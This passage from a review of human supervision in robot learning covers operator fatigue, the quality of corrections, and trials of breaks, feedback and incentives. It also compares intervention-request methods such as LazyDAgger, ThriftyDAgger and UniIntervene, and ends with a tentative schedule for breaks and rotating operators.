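### When the correction itself is poor

In the first example, late takeovers reduced the share of failures corrected promptly from 96% to 84%. Suppose also that 10% of prompt corrections are clumsy at the start of the session and 20% after an hour. The share of failures corrected both promptly and cleanly then falls from 86% to 67%.

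Pauses, detours and inconsistency affect the data differently. If an operator takes over and hesitates for one second, a system recording ten steps a second stores ten examples of doing nothing in the middle of a failure. A robot that imitates them may hesitate too, as in *ROVE*. Detours teach the robot to take longer routes, as in AgiBot's experiment. Inconsistency can be worse than either. If an operator goes left around a post half the time and right the other half, a simple network that learns the average will steer into the post.

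SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, uses inconsistency to decide how far to trust the operator. It learns the average human action in each situation and how much the human actions vary. It then aims to keep the robot within a limit:

distance between the robot's action and the average human action ≤ κ × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the human actions and κ is a constant. If people's movements vary by 1 millimeter when they reach for an object and 10 millimeters when they hang it on a hook, the robot may stray ten times as far from the human average at the hook. SiLRI enforces this with a weight, λ, that grows in situations where the robot exceeds the limit. The robot learns by minimizing:

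[−Q + λ × (distance from the average human action)²] / (λ + 1)

Q is the estimated future reward. A large λ makes the robot imitate the human, while a λ near zero lets it pursue reward. When a robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled at about 0.3.

To test the effect of worse corrections, the researchers had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train a robot to push a T-shaped block. The skilled operator averaged 99 steps to finish the task, and the unskilled one averaged 125. After an hour, HG-DAgger averaged 63% success across the two operators, but the lower end of its range fell to 40%. SiLRI averaged about 74% during the last ten minutes and was more stable. This fits the idea that poor corrections harm imitation more, but each method had only one run per operator. Lack of skill is also only a stand-in for fatigue, since a tired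 expert may make different mistakes from a rested beginner.

In another task, a robot had to hang a decorative knot on a small hook. SiLRI reached a steady 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger's fell to 40% late in training. The researchers attribute the drop to imperfect corrections, which accumulated because the knot was soft and the hook was hard to hit. The operator may also have been getting tired by then, which would look the same in the results. In a different task, a version of SiLRI with a fixed λ learned quickly, then similarly got worse as more imperfect corrections came in.

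SiLRI would handle some effects of fatigue better than others. If a tired operator's hand becomes unsteady, σ rises and the robot relies less on the corrections. But if the operator starts taking the same detour every time, σ stays low and the robot relies on the detour. Because SiLRI pools old and new corrections, unsteady corrections in the second hour could also make the robot rely less on the good ones from the first.

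The researchers also found that the timing of interventions strongly affected training, so they wrote a procedure for operators. After a few full demonstrations, the operator lets the robot fail the first time it goes badly wrong. If it goes wrong twice in the same place, the operator intervenes earlier on the next attempt. After five failed attempts in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The researchers admit that people can't follow this procedure strictly. The operator has to remember where the robot failed and how often, and this memory may be one of the first things to suffer from fatigue.

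### A model in which every mistake means starting again

The late-takeover model treats each failure separately. *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (Hod, 2026) instead models a worker who must complete N operations in a row, such as adding cards to a house of cards. Any mistake sends the worker back to the beginning, and the chance of success in each operation, s(t), falls as the worker tires.

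Let F(t) be the share of workers who haven't finished after t operations, and let Q(t) be the product of the chances of success in the last N operations. Once the first N operations are over, a worker can finish at operation t only by making a mistake just before those N operations and then getting all of them right. This gives:

F(t) = F(t − 1) − Q(t) × [1 − s(t − N − 1)] × F(t − N − 1)

When success has become rare, F(t) is approximately F₀ × exp(−∫Q dt), where F₀ is the share of workers who haven't finished when the integral starts. Everyone eventually finishes only if the integral grows without limit. The chance of success can therefore fall no faster than in proportion to t^(−1/N), or some workers will never finish.

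Long sequences can tolerate very little fatigue. The chance of success at the boundary halves each time the number of operations quadruples when N is 2, but only with each 1,024-fold increase when N is 10.

Hod doesn't fit the model to human data, and the model's assumptions match robot supervision poorly. The simplified formula applies to workers who fail at most operations, whereas the operator in the worked example is late for only 16% of failures even after an hour. The model also assumes that the worker never rests and that the chance of success, s(t), eventually falls to zero, whereas performance in laboratory watches usually levels off. If s(t) levels off anywhere above zero, every worker eventually finishes, although it may take a very long time.

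Restarts do matter for long robot tasks. Suppose an assembly has ten moments at which the operator must take over within two seconds to save the robot, and one late takeover ruins the attempt. With the shares from the first example, a fresh operator would make all ten takeovers in time in 65% of attempts, and the same operator an hour later in 17%. If the robot had meanwhile improved enough to need saving only twice, the tired operator would succeed in 70% of attempts.

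## Trials of ways to keep operators alert or relieve them

To reduce late takeovers, a laboratory can try to keep its operators alert or change the robot so that it needs less of their attention. Psychologists have tested ways to keep people alert, mostly on students who watched a screen for half an hour or less. Robotics researchers have tested ways to relieve the operator, but they usually count interventions and don't measure operators' alertness.

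### Rest

Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, gave 266 students a short but very demanding monitoring task. A small oval flashed every 1.2 seconds, and the students pressed a key if it was 25 millimeters from the center of the screen but not if it was 20. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for 1.76 minutes while a countdown ran on the screen. Another group watched for a rare letter instead, and the remaining students kept watching the ovals. Everyone then did another 53 seconds of the oval task. Helton and Russell measured sensitivity with A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

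| During the interruption | A′ before | A′ after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Watching for letters | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| More of the same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Only the students who rested became more sensitive, and they also slowed down the least. Watching for letters did not improve sensitivity but roughly halved the slowing. A second experiment with 521 students doubled the length of each block and added two memory tasks as interruptions. Students who rested again did best, and those who watched without interruption did worst.

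Helton and Russell think a countdown to the end of a break matters, because people who don't know when the break will end have to keep watching for it, which makes the break another vigilance task. A robot operator waiting for the arm to finish a scripted reset may be in the same position, and a dozen such pauses may help less than one proper break.

The first experiment took under five minutes, so it can't show how long the benefit of a break lasts. *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* tested 15-minute breaks in the middle of a longer task. Both rest and exercise made people respond faster immediately afterward, but the benefit of rest was gone by the end of the session. The same team had earlier found no significant benefit from a five-minute rest. The paper also cites an experiment by Lim and Kwok that compared three break lengths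 and found that performance recovered more after longer breaks but then declined more steeply. One long break in a three-hour session may therefore do little to improve performance in the last hour.

What people do while they rest may matter less. *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a meta-analysis of five vigilance experiments, which found no clear evidence that pictures of nature restored attention better than the comparison conditions did.

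### Switching to another task

In 2011 Ariga and Lleras, at the University of Illinois, reported that brief interruptions could prevent the decline in performance. Their participants memorized some digits and then did a long, repetitive visual task. Performance fell in most groups but held steady in the one that had to respond to the digits from time to time. According to the university's news bureau, Lleras's explanation is that people stay focused by briefly dropping a goal and then taking it up again.

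Helton and Russell disputed this in 2012, reporting that brief mental breaks didn't reliably keep people focused. In their *Rest is best*, the letter-watching group also switched from one goal to another, but its sensitivity fell about as much as if it had never switched.

Other trials found more benefit from switching tasks. Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, compared uninterrupted watching with a rest and with a different, demanding task, and found that both interruptions helped. In Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki's *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, 45 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 for about half an hour. Halfway through, one group watched a three-minute landscape film, one did a Stroop task (a test of ignoring distracting information), and one continued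 without a break. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that had no break. Compared with that group, the Stroop group did significantly better (p = 0.042) but the film group did not (p = 0.10), though with 13 to 17 people per group, this is weak evidence that the two breaks differ.

Neither break reduced mind wandering, which rose through the session in all three groups. The breaks preserved accuracy only when students said they were concentrating. If that holds for robot supervision, an operator who returns from a break will judge the robot's motions better while paying attention, but will daydream just as often. Lapses caused most of the extra late takeovers in the worked model, so a short break might not prevent most of them.

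These results are compatible if a new task helps more when its demands differ more from those of the old one. Watching for letters is much like watching for ovals, and moving from one robot arm to the next would be a similarly small change for an operator. Sorting parts for ten minutes would be a larger one. In either case, the operator has to stop the first task before starting the second. *Is semantic vigilance impaired by narrative memory* (2018) notes that many studies have found that people perform worse when they do two tasks at once.

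### Money

Esterman, Grosso and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested whether the way people earn a reward affects the decline in attention over time. Thirty-six people watched pictures that changed every 0.8 seconds and pressed a key for city scenes but not for mountains, which made up a tenth of the pictures. They started each of two tasks with $18. In one task, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed the key for a mountain. In the other, a single mountain with a green outline put the whole $18 at stake. Participants expected it at any moment, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

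When the small losses came first, sensitivity fell by 0.08 a minute, or about 0.8 over the ten minutes. An earlier study by the same team had also found that paying people made them more accurate overall, but they declined as fast as people who earned nothing. The threat of one large loss did reduce the decline, most clearly in people who had already done the other task. Esterman and colleagues had predicted this because the amount at stake shrinks as a run of small payments nears its end, whereas the threat of a large loss stays constant.

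Financial incentives can also help when they are introduced late in a task. Esterman and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance recovered when the researchers offered an incentive after two hours. According to *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, incentives work best when people are reminded of them during the task.

A robot laboratory could reproduce the large loss by making a bonus depend on catching one unannounced test failure. But an operator with a lot to lose might take over whenever the robot wobbles, which would protect the bonus but interfere with the robot's learning. These experiments would not have revealed that problem, because none of their participants were supervising a robot that learns by exploring.

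### Feedback on performance

Robison, Flores and Rudd ran the largest of these trials, described in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. In their first experiment, 595 students did a nine-minute task in which they pressed a key whenever they saw a "0" among Ds and backward Ds. Each character was visible for 40 milliseconds. All the students had a ten-second pause after every 90 characters, but only half saw a score, which was their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate.

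Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.17 per block without feedback and by 0.03 with it, or by a total of 0.68 and 0.12 from the first block to the last. Some of the difference came from a jump in the feedback group's performance right after it saw its first score.

Robison and colleagues list thirteen papers in which feedback improved detection and four in which it did not, with one paper on both lists. Random scores have also helped when participants believed them, so feedback may work partly by making people feel that someone is checking. In one experiment, soldiers who trained with feedback were better at finding roadside bombs in a later test without it, but their performance still declined during that test. Good training before a session is therefore unlikely to replace feedback during it.

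An operator can be scored only if someone knows when the operator should have taken over. In a simulator, researchers could insert saved failures and report how many the operator caught. With a real robot, a colleague could review the last ten minutes of video during a break. The score should count needless takeovers as well as missed failures, as the students' scores did, or operators will learn to take over too often.

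### Chimes in a four-hour drone mission

All of these tasks kept people busy every second or two, whereas Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to help people who had almost nothing to do. The runner-up in Hart's earlier drone experiment had done very well while switching between the mission and a long conversation, so the researchers wanted to know whether a sound could prompt other people to switch their attention as regularly.

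Nine MIT students, seven men and two women aged 18 to 24, each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions on different days. As in Hart's experiment, they sat three to a room with plenty of distractions. Each session had six targets to find, half of them hostile. Each student earned $400, and the best performer also received a $250 gift card.

In one session, the students heard four chimes at a time, like a doorbell, through wireless headphones. The number of chimes rose and fell in cycles over the four hours. The chimes followed a preset program and only reminded students to look at the mission, whether or not anything was happening there. The other session had no such chimes, and the order of the two sessions varied. Two researchers watched all 18 four-hour videos and classified the students' attention.

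The chimes had no reliable effect on how busy the students were, how they divided their attention or how well they did, though scores were a little lower with the chimes. Some students found the chimes confusing because they were already watching the mission when the reminder to pay attention sounded. They hardly needed the chimes, since they watched the mission for 64% of the time on average and ignored it for only 12%. They also scored low on a questionnaire about proneness to boredom, averaging 7.8 compared with about 10.5 for the US population.

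For one student, attention did rise and fall with the number of chimes. He was the most distracted person in the chime condition, ignoring the mission for 31% of the session. He scored above the group's average with the chimes and below it without them. Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest from this that chimes may suit easily distracted people.

This evidence is thin. His score was lower with the chimes than without them, though the chime session was also his first. The researchers also looked for a link between chimes and attention in each of nine people. If they used the usual 5% threshold for each person, they had about a 37% chance of finding at least one link by luck. They recommended repeating the experiment with people who struggle to stay attentive, which would be a much better test.

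### Fewer switches of control

The remaining trials change the robot. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce how often control passes between robot and human. They started from SafeDAgger, a robot-gated method in which the human takes over when a classifier predicts that the robot's next action would differ too much from the human's. But SafeDAgger often returns control too early, so the robot soon needs help again.

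LazyDAgger uses a stricter test for returning control. While the human is in charge, it compares the human's action with the one the robot would have taken, and hands control back only when the two are much closer than the threshold for requesting help. The researchers define the burden on the human as:

burden = L × number of switches + number of human actions

L is the burden of one switch, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each involve 20 switches, so the total burden is 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each involve only 4 switches, so the total is 4L + 20.

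In three simulated walking tasks, with a program in the human's role, LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. The researchers also had a person help a real robot smooth, align and fold a cloth, ten times with each method. The robot was no longer learning by then. Switches fell from 53 with SafeDAgger to 21 with LazyDAgger, human actions rose from 34 to 43, and successful folds rose from two to eight. By the formula, LazyDAgger is less of a burden whenever a switch adds more burden than 0.28 of an action, which almost any real switch would.

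The formula leaves out watching and tiredness, and treats a switch in the ninetieth minute the same as one in the fifth. Fewer switches should still help a tired operator, because people correct badly while they are adapting to the robot's pose. Repeated long interventions can destabilize training in HIL-SERL, but not in LazyDAgger, which learns by imitation.

### A robot that requests help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, changed the reasons for requesting help. Their robot has several networks trained on different samples of the human's data, and it measures novelty by how much their proposed actions disagree. It also estimates the chance that the attempt will succeed:

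risk = 1 − estimated chance of success

The robot requests help when either novelty or risk passes a threshold. The operator chooses a percentage, such as 1%, and the software sets each threshold so that only 1% of situations seen so far would exceed it. The risk estimate catches familiar but delicate moments that a novelty test alone would miss, such as a ring wedged against the peg it should slide over.

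Ten people aged 18 to 37 then supervised three simulated robots that threaded rings onto pegs. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs, until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they had no time for the game because they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in.

| Method | Interventions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found | Time at the controls |
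|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | No card game | 533 of 793 seconds |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 of 613 seconds |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 of 610 seconds |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 of 626 seconds |

ThriftyDAgger did best on every measure. Participants also rated mental demand and frustration lower with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They rated these on scales from 1 to 5, from memory, after trying all four methods.

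The study shows that having robots request help can work much better than having a person watch three robots at once. It can't show whether this also works better than watching one robot, which is the usual arrangement during training. Each run lasted only 10 to 13 minutes, and even with ThriftyDAgger people spent 58% of the time at the controls, so nobody sat through a quiet stretch long enough to get bored.

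Fewer interventions can also mean more manual work. In a separate training run of 10,000 steps with a single robot, the human intervened 84 times under ThriftyDAgger and 124 times under HG-DAgger. But the interventions were much longer under ThriftyDAgger, so the human controlled about 42% of the steps, compared with 17% under HG-DAgger. This would have been harder for an operator with a tired arm, although the robot learned more under ThriftyDAgger, succeeding alone in 73% of tests instead of 57%.

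### Software that makes the corrections

UniIntervene, the predecessor of UniIntervene++, handles many of the interventions itself. It estimates the value of the situation, V, from 0 to 1, and compares the gain at each recent step with an expected gain, ε:

risk = (1 − V) × Σ γⁱ(ε − gain i steps ago)

The sum runs over the last K steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives older steps less weight. Risk is high when the robot has made little progress for a while and is still far from finishing. The software then searches its records for a failure like this one, finds a good state that the robot reached afterward, and steers the arm toward a similar state.

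Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested *UniIntervene* on five real tasks, including inserting computer memory and folding a towel. Human control fell from 34.3% of robot steps with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, a 57% reduction. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, with 20 tests per task. At these rates, in an hour of robot motion, the operator would spend about 9 minutes in control instead of 21, and 51 minutes watching instead of 39.

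AutoSERL removes human corrections altogether. Liu et al. record one demonstration and use it to guide the arm. If the arm strays more than 2 centimeters from the relevant part of the demonstrated path, the software returns it to the path, unless that would mean moving backward along it. If the arm gets stuck near the target for 20 steps, the software returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. In the trials with a fixed starting position, this guidance switched off once the robot had succeeded in an attempt with fewer than ten automatic interventions.

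AutoSERL reached a 100% success rate at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks, which included plugging in a USB connector and hanging up a spoon. After eight minutes of training on USB insertion with AutoSERL, the robot succeeded in all 50 tests. With SERL, an older method without interventions, it succeeded in 20 of 50 after the same training time. But these comparisons kept the starting positions fixed, and every task involved one object in the hand and one target, which suits a method that follows a recorded path.

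The operator also still had to judge the robot's attempts, because Liu et al. labeled successes by hand. Nobody corrected the attempts, which removed the risk of a clumsy correction, but the operator could still give the robot a wrong reward, perhaps after labeling fifty successes in a row.

### Requested and volunteered feedback

If a person only has to judge the robot, the software can prompt them for feedback or let them volunteer it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects from crates while a robot carried the crates around a workshop, and gave a thumbs up or down on whether it kept enough distance from others. One group answered a prompt after every third delivery, while the other opened the feedback window whenever they wanted.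 Sessions lasted at most 15 minutes.

People who received prompts gave an average of 9.2 ratings, compared with 5.2 from people who gave ratings without being asked. The groups didn't differ credibly in workload or in the time they spent on each rating. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones, and the volunteered ratings were a much better match for people's later reports of how safe they had felt. There was also weak evidence that the volunteered ratings tracked how close the robot had come to hitting the participant.

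Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompts came just after a successful delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs up. Their analysis also makes voluntary feedback look better than it should, because it excludes four of the 48 people who finished. These four gave no feedback, and were presumably free not to. The main risk of relying on voluntary feedback is that people won't give any, especially when they are tired.

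The robot in this experiment didn't learn from the ratings, and rating its distance is much easier than correcting its grasp. The result still suggests that an operator who mostly answers requests should also be able to step in without being asked.

### Whether relief makes the remaining watch harder

Systems that reduce interventions can make the operator's remaining work worse. With UniIntervene, the operator watches for longer, does less and sees fewer failures that need a person. Similar conditions led to passive fatigue in the driving simulator and long idle stretches in the drone missions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that fewer interventions can lower costs, but withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety or keep the robot from finishing.

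The objection is strong, but a higher miss rate doesn't always mean more missed failures:

missed failures = all failures × share left to the operator × operator's miss rate

Having software handle some of a robot's failures reduces the number missed, unless the operator's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the number of failures falls. Suppose a robot fails 40 times an hour and an operator working alone misses 5% of the failures, or two an hour. If software handled 57% of the failures, about 17 would be left, and the operator could miss almost 12% of those before the total rose above two. If software handled 90%, four would be left, and the operator could miss half of them before the total rose above two.

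However, the failures still left to the operator may be the worst ones. Deng and colleagues designed UniIntervene to respond to a sustained lack of progress and ignore brief dips in value, so it handles stalls best. A tired operator could handle those too, because a stuck arm leaves time to react. UniIntervene is more likely to leave the operator to deal with a part that suddenly slips from the gripper. The operator now rarely sees such slips and has a second or two to react.

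Supporters of robot-gated methods can reply that an operator who receives alerts doesn't have to watch at all. The card players in the ThriftyDAgger study had a game to occupy them while they waited for alerts. Unlike the MIT chimes, these alerts also meant that a particular robot needed help.

This reply holds only if the robot's detector misses very few failures, because no operator is watching for the ones it misses. It should at least miss a smaller share than a watching operator would. In the worked model, the operator was late for 4% of failures at the start and 16% after an hour, so a detector that missed 10% would be worse than a fresh operator but better than one who had been watching for an hour.

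Published detectors miss some failures. In the cloth experiment, both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight happened because the robot didn't request help when it needed it. During ring-threading training, all 83 attempts succeeded when a person decided when to step in, compared with 76 of 86 when ThriftyDAgger requested help. Some of those ten failures may have come from the time limit, so they don't give an exact miss rate. Hoque and colleagues report that all 20 attempts after training succeeded with help available, but a method with a true failure rate of 14% would also achieve this about one time in twenty.

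An alert also has to come early enough for the operator to respond. The LazyDAgger study assumes that the robot can pause while the human gets ready, and in the ThriftyDAgger study robots sometimes waited in a queue. A robot arm can wait while it is holding a card, but not when it has just dropped it. Alerts therefore work best in tasks where the robot can stop safely.

Asking the operator to watch for failures alongside an automatic detector may add little protection, because people check an automated system less when it has been reliable. If the detector and the operator each missed 10% of failures independently, only 1% would escape both. If the operator came to rely on the detector and stopped looking, that figure would rise toward 10%. A laboratory should either let the operator do something else or insert test failures without alerts to check whether the operator is watching.

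### Session length, breaks and rotation

None of these trials compared session lengths for people supervising a learning robot. The controlled studies support rest with a known end, and the trials of longer breaks suggest that their benefits fade. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* concludes that monotonous, continuous work needs the most frequent rest. These findings favor several breaks over one long one but don't establish how far apart they should be.

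Rotation has less support. Switching to a different kind of task helped in two of the trials, while switching to a similar monitoring task helped much less. But in the three-day experiment by Warm and colleagues, alternating hourly between monitoring and data entry didn't keep people fresh. Rotating operators between robots is therefore a weaker remedy than giving them something else to do.

*Fleet-DAgger*, by Hoque, Chen and colleagues, describes a system that could make it easier to rotate operators. It ranks robots by how badly they need help and assigns each to a free person from a shared pool. The model assumes that everyone in the pool acts identically, so it assigns requests regardless of how long each person has been working. A laboratory could add time since the last break to the assignment rule, though nobody appears to have tested this.

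A laboratory that needs a schedule now could start with the following one. **The schedule as a whole rests on judgment alone.**

| Practice | Support |
|---|---|
| Take a break after at most 30 minutes of supervision | Trials support breaks; the interval is a judgment based on how early the decline appears in laboratory watches |
| Rest for five to ten minutes, away from the robot, with a visible countdown | Trials support a known end; they disagree about how short a useful break can be |
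| Show a score for caught failures and needless takeovers at each break | Feedback worked in a nine-minute screen task; using it with robots is a judgment |
| Change operators after about 90 minutes, and give the first one work other than watching | Judgment alone |

Changing operators can make the training data worse. New operators may do the task in their own way, which makes the corrections less consistent, and they may step in too readily at first. It would be sensible to change operators between training rounds, agree in advance on how to do each correction, and label the data by operator. If the robot gets worse after a change, the laboratory can use the labels to check whether the new operator's corrections are responsible.
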